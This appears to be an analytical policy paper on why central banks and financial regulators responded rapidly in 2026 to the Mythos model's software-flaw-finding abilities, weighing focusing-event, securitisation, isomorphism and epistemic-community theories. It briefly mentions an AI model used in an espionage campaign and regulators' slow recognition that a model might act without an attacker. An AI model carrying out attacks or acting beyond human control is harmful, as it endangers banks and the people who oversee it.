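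Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that draws attention to a problem. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), Thomas Birkland narrowed the term in 1997 to sudden and fairly rare events. Under his definition, the event must also reveal actual or possible harm to a particular place or group, and officials and the public must learn about it at almost the same time. If Mythos was such an event, attention should have jumped and officials should have responded with measures they already had.

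*Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) describes a natural history museum in Berkeley where biologists, amateur collectors and university administrators worked together without agreeing on what the work was for. They managed this partly because they shared "boundary objects", such as a species of bird or the terrain of California, which each group could use in its own way but all recognised as the same thing. An unpatched software flaw could play the same role for AI labs, cybersecurity specialists, financial regulators and central banks, letting them cooperate while still disagreeing about what the danger was.

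Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde argued in 1998 that when people accept a claim that something threatens their survival, they will tolerate emergency measures that break normal rules. They did not think hacking was such a threat, because it had "no cascading effects on other security issues". Hansen and Nissenbaum disagreed in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009). They found that cyber warnings rely heavily on imagined disasters in which one failure causes many others, and that technical experts have unusual authority because few people can check what they say. This theory predicts dramatic language followed by exceptional measures.

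*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, first published in 1983) explains why organisations in the same field become similar. Governments or funders may force them to, they may copy one another when they are unsure what to do, or they may employ people with the same professional training. If this applies to regulators, they would have issued similar texts in quick succession, especially where they knew little about AI models.

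### Three cases in which finance stayed calmer

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic published its report on the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude. Smith (2025) reported for Fortune that the company called it the first documented large-scale attack of its kind, and the law firm Paul, Weiss noted that the targets included financial institutions. A US House committee invited Anthropic's chief executive to testify, but no finance ministry is known to have summoned its banks. The campaign also barely featured in the Bank of England's discussion of AI in March 2026 or in Bailey's April letter to the G20. So finance reacted much less, at least in public.

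A simple version of focusing-event theory does not easily explain this, because the espionage campaign had real victims, whereas Mythos had only shown what an attacker might do. Birkland's definition of a focusing event covers both. DeLeo and colleagues point out that he wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which ones will attract attention, but that does not explain why these two attracted different amounts of it.

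Part of the reason may be that the espionage report gave banks little to do, because Anthropic had already closed the accounts and the campaign was over. Mythos, by contrast, had found thousands of software flaws, most of them still unfixed. There was also a rough deadline for fixing them, because Anthropic expected other developers to catch up before long.

It is harder to show that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caused less alarm than Mythos. Within weeks it matched Mythos on AISI's short hacking tasks, though it was worse at writing exploits. No emergency meeting about it is publicly known, but officials had little reason to call a second one about the same problem. In late May Bailey still wanted Mythos for British banks, although they could already use GPT-5.5. But by then Britain's joint statement and the G7 communiqué were about frontier models in general, so GPT-5.5 may have added to an alarm that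 already existed.

If finance did react less to GPT-5.5, hacking ability alone cannot explain the reaction to Mythos. Mythos came first, and Anthropic withheld it from the public. Either difference could explain the stronger reaction, and we can't tell which from only two models.

Biological risk is a more useful comparison, because the labs had treated it as at least as serious as hacking. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological weapons. OpenAI first treated a model as High risk for biology that July, about seven months before it did so for hacking. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes the US government's main testing centre as concentrating on cyber, biological and chemical risks.

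Among the risks from AI, central banks seem to have taken up only hacking. Britain's joint statement, the ECB's letter to banks and the ESRB's warning were all about software. It is difficult to prove that central banks ignored other risks, since they plan for pandemics and somebody may have raised AI-designed diseases in private. The size of the possible damage cannot explain the focus on hacking, as Covid-19 did far more harm to the world economy than any cyber attack has.

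Kingdon's theory helps explain this difference. Cairney and Zahariadis conclude from it that officials may give a problem lasting attention only when they know that a solution exists. A supervisor can tell a bank to install patches faster, but can do very little about a pathogen. Banks, security researchers and supervisors were also used to dealing with software flaws, which gave them something in common to work on, as Star and Griesemer's theory would suggest. Expert influence explains the difference less well, because the labs and government testers warned about both dangers. So does the naming of a security threat, since an engineered disease is at least as frightening as a broken payment system.

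### Existing rules and full diaries

Financial authorities had rules, testing schemes and specialist staff before Mythos. European regulators told the Financial Times (republished in The Irish Times) that they had focused on cyber threats for several years, and that these threats had intensified after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. "We are not starting from scratch," said François-Louis Michaud of the European Banking Authority. British regulators responded by stressing the importance of meeting existing resilience requirements, according to Linklaters, a law firm.

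Kingdon thought a crisis was most likely to hold officials' attention if it reinforced a concern "already in the back of people's minds", as cyber attacks certainly were. Some proposals also already existed but needed a reason to proceed. In January, when British MPs were mainly worried about banks' own use of AI, they asked for AI and cloud companies to be designated as critical suppliers. In April they could cite Mythos as the reason for the same demand.

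Existing rules let regulators respond quickly and made their advice familiar. But they cannot explain why the response came in April, because nearly all the rules were already in force when Anthropic published the espionage report.

Bailey's two posts help explain how the concern reached the G20, but not why it spread to finance when it did. As Governor of the Bank of England he heard the concerns of British banks and supervisors, and as chair of the FSB he could put them in a letter to the G20 without having to persuade someone else to write it. But he had held both posts since July 2025, before the espionage report appeared, and he is not known to have warned the G20 about that report. American and Canadian officials also met their banks about Mythos before he first spoke about it prominently. Another chair might have made less of the subject in August, but people in finance would probably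 still have known about it.

Two meetings in Washington helped the news spread in April. An industry gathering had already brought many American bank chiefs to the city, and the IMF and World Bank held their spring meetings a week later. The espionage report, by contrast, had come out about four weeks after the two institutions' previous full round of meetings, when officials had gone home. Without the April meetings, the news would probably still have spread through the press and by telephone, but perhaps over weeks instead of days.

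Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos may have mattered more than any of this. Giving up sales made the company's warning more believable. Finance officials were also used to asking whether some countries' banks had an unfair advantage, and the restriction raised that question. Because most officials could not try the model, they depended on what others told them about it.

### Did officials follow the experts?

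Financial authorities relied heavily on AISI's tests when they wrote their analyses, but there is less evidence that experts influenced them in the first days. The Federal Reserve had no access to Mythos for at least three months after it helped to warn the banks, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC article republished by ChinaTechNews.com. It must therefore have relied on Anthropic or other parts of the government for information about the model. In Britain, AISI knew about the model early, but Bailey did not receive the warning until after the announcement, if his recollection is right.

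Haas also allowed that experts can create the shock themselves when their findings reach the news. This describes the events of April rather well, but it makes his theory hard to separate from Kingdon's, because Anthropic's announcement was both expert advice and the event that drew attention.

The people involved also lacked a shared standard of evidence, one of Haas's requirements for an epistemic community. Testers, security researchers and supervisors each trusted a different kind of proof. Haas noted that a study of bank regulators in the same journal issue had found that they differed from true epistemic communities. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, criticizes most later research for looking only at scientists and at single cases. Researchers who study only one case can easily find some experts and credit them with the result.

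AISI, the labs and some of the academics who worked with them may well form an epistemic community. Their tests shaped how people in finance measured the danger, but the group had much less influence on what officials thought the danger was, since officials mostly left out loss of control.

### Security language, ordinary measures

Some warnings in 2026 were as dramatic as the security theory predicts. In June, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said models like Mythos "can be used to destroy the financial system" and called the model "just the beginning", according to Stan (2026), in *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*. Nothing of the kind had happened, which is typical of the warnings Hansen and Nissenbaum studied. They observed that such warnings are easy to dismiss as exaggerated without an earlier catastrophe, but hard to ignore because of the possible damage.

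The financial authorities' measures were much less dramatic. They held meetings, wrote letters and asked for action plans under existing rules. At the spring meetings, Bailey was still asking what the "optimum moment" was to set rules for AI, because acting too early might distort its development. The clearest exceptional measure, the American export directive in June, came from the Commerce Department, not a financial authority.

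Estonia had a similar experience in 2007, after attackers took down the websites of its government, news media and two largest banks. Hansen and Nissenbaum write that Estonia failed to persuade its NATO allies to treat this as a military attack. But NATO sent help and later supported a cyber defence centre in Tallinn. In both cases the audience accepted that the problem was urgent, but not that it justified extraordinary powers.

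### How much did regulators copy one another?

The reading list attached to the ECB's July letter shows that regulators were borrowing from each other by the summer. In August, *Nya hotet mot bankerna stavas AI och inte kredit* (Colliander, 2026) described supervisors, consultancies and banks all turning their attention from loan losses to AI-driven cyber risk. This is good evidence of copying, but it does not show that the copying was thoughtless, because it is sensible to read what others have written when facing uncertainty.

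The first regulators to respond were more likely reacting to the same news than copying one another. In April, Canada's bank regulator sent the technology chiefs of banks an email that named Claude Mythos. The email became public only in July, after an access-to-information request, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*. Regulators elsewhere could not have copied it in April unless somebody showed it to them.

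American officials moved first but set few written expectations, while Britain, the euro area and Australia wrote detailed letters. Each authority seems to have used the methods it already had, so the others did not simply follow the most powerful country. Imitation therefore explains some of the wording of the later documents, but little about why the concern began to spread.

Ideas from finance have also spread to AI research. Mehta proposes safety requirements for AI labs based on Basel III, the international rules on bank capital. One of his measures multiplies the computing power used to train a model by two scores between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and users it can affect. A model with 100 units of computing power and scores of 0.8 and 0.5 would get a result of 40. A higher result would call for more testing or tighter controls.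 Mehta acknowledges that the numbers are only estimates.

### Why attention did not move on

Cairney and Zahariadis write that most windows of opportunity close before anyone can use them, because attention moves to another problem. The window for AI security stayed open for at least eight months. *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* (Morina, 2026) reported on 22 October, the day after the emergency PHP fixes, that security agencies were urging organisations to update immediately or take systems offline.

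New events after April probably kept attention on the subject. Without them, the spring alarm might have faded, leaving AI as one of many cyber risks. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event rarely opens a window for policy change, and that officials respond to accumulated experience. The Hugging Face incident followed in July 2026, OpenAI's warning about Astra in August and the PHP flaws in October. Bailey's most urgent letter came after the first two.

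But officials may keep paying attention to an event without learning the right lesson from it. Birkland has since called his original theory of focusing events "rather mechanistic", and thinks the idea that such events teach officials about the "real" problems needs careful consideration. After Mythos, regulators quickly learned that banks had to patch faster, but were slower to consider that a model might act without an attacker.

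### Climate change took much longer

Central banks had taken up a concern from outside finance before. On 29 September 2015 Mark Carney, who held the two posts that Bailey later held, told insurers at Lloyd's of London that climate change could threaten financial stability. He said floods and storms would cause losses, victims might sue polluters, and fossil fuel companies could suddenly lose value as economies moved to cleaner energy. The FSB set up a task force, which published recommendations in 2017 on what companies should disclose about climate risks. That December eight central banks and supervisors founded the Network for Greening the Financial System, which later grew to more than 100 members.

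| Step | Climate change | AI-enabled hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent warning | September 2015 | April 2026 |
| Bank of England's written expectations | April 2019 | May 2026 |
| Bank of England stress test | Results in May 2022 | AI threats to join a 2027 test |

The Bank issued written expectations on climate about three and a half years after Carney's speech, but did so only 38 days after the Mythos announcement. The second response is less impressive than it looks, because Carney had to start a new programme, whereas the Bank had been testing banks with simulated cyber attacks since 2014 and Mythos made that work more urgent.

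The evidence about AI was weaker than the evidence about climate change, so better evidence does not explain the difference. Climate scientists had decades of measurements, and the main doubt was how and when warming would hurt banks. In April 2026, finance officials had a company's announcement and, within a week, one set of government tests. They also had to guess how hacking would cause a financial crisis.

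Time pressure is a better explanation. Carney called climate change a "tragedy of the horizon" because most of the damage would come after the people in charge had left their jobs. Hansen and Nissenbaum similarly contrast environmental threats, which usually build up gradually, with cyber disasters, which people imagine happening all at once. A threat that people expect to strike suddenly leaves less time for argument.

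AI security was also less contentious than climate risk. Critics accused central banks of using climate risk to make policy that belonged to elected governments, and in January 2023 Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said the Fed would not be a "climate policymaker". Hardly anyone objects when a supervisor asks a bank to fix its software. A similar dispute over AI begins when central bankers want a say in how developers release models, which the G20 has so far declined to discuss in public.

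The Federal Reserve joined the climate network in December 2020 and left in January 2025, and American bank regulators withdrew their climate guidance for large banks that October. Regulators had not visibly retreated from work on AI-enabled hacking by December 2026, but eight months is too short to judge. The work on patching and recovery is probably less likely to be abandoned, because banks lose money when they are hacked and both American parties want to prevent hacks. Requests for international control over models would be easier to abandon because, like much of the climate work, they depend on American cooperation.

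### What private records could change

The public record supports Kingdon's theory together with the plainer causes. A sudden event drew attention to a problem that officials already knew how to work on, and Anthropic's restriction and the Washington meetings made the concern spread faster. Star and Griesemer's account helps explain how the groups worked together afterwards, but not why they started in April.

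This ranking could change, because the most important conversations were private. If AISI warned the Bank of England in March, experts mattered more than Bailey's recollection suggests. If the US Treasury acted because of the leak rather than a briefing from Anthropic, the press mattered more and the company's contacts mattered less. Notes from the days before the Treasury meeting would be the most useful evidence, since they could show who first decided that a new AI model was a matter for bank chiefs.
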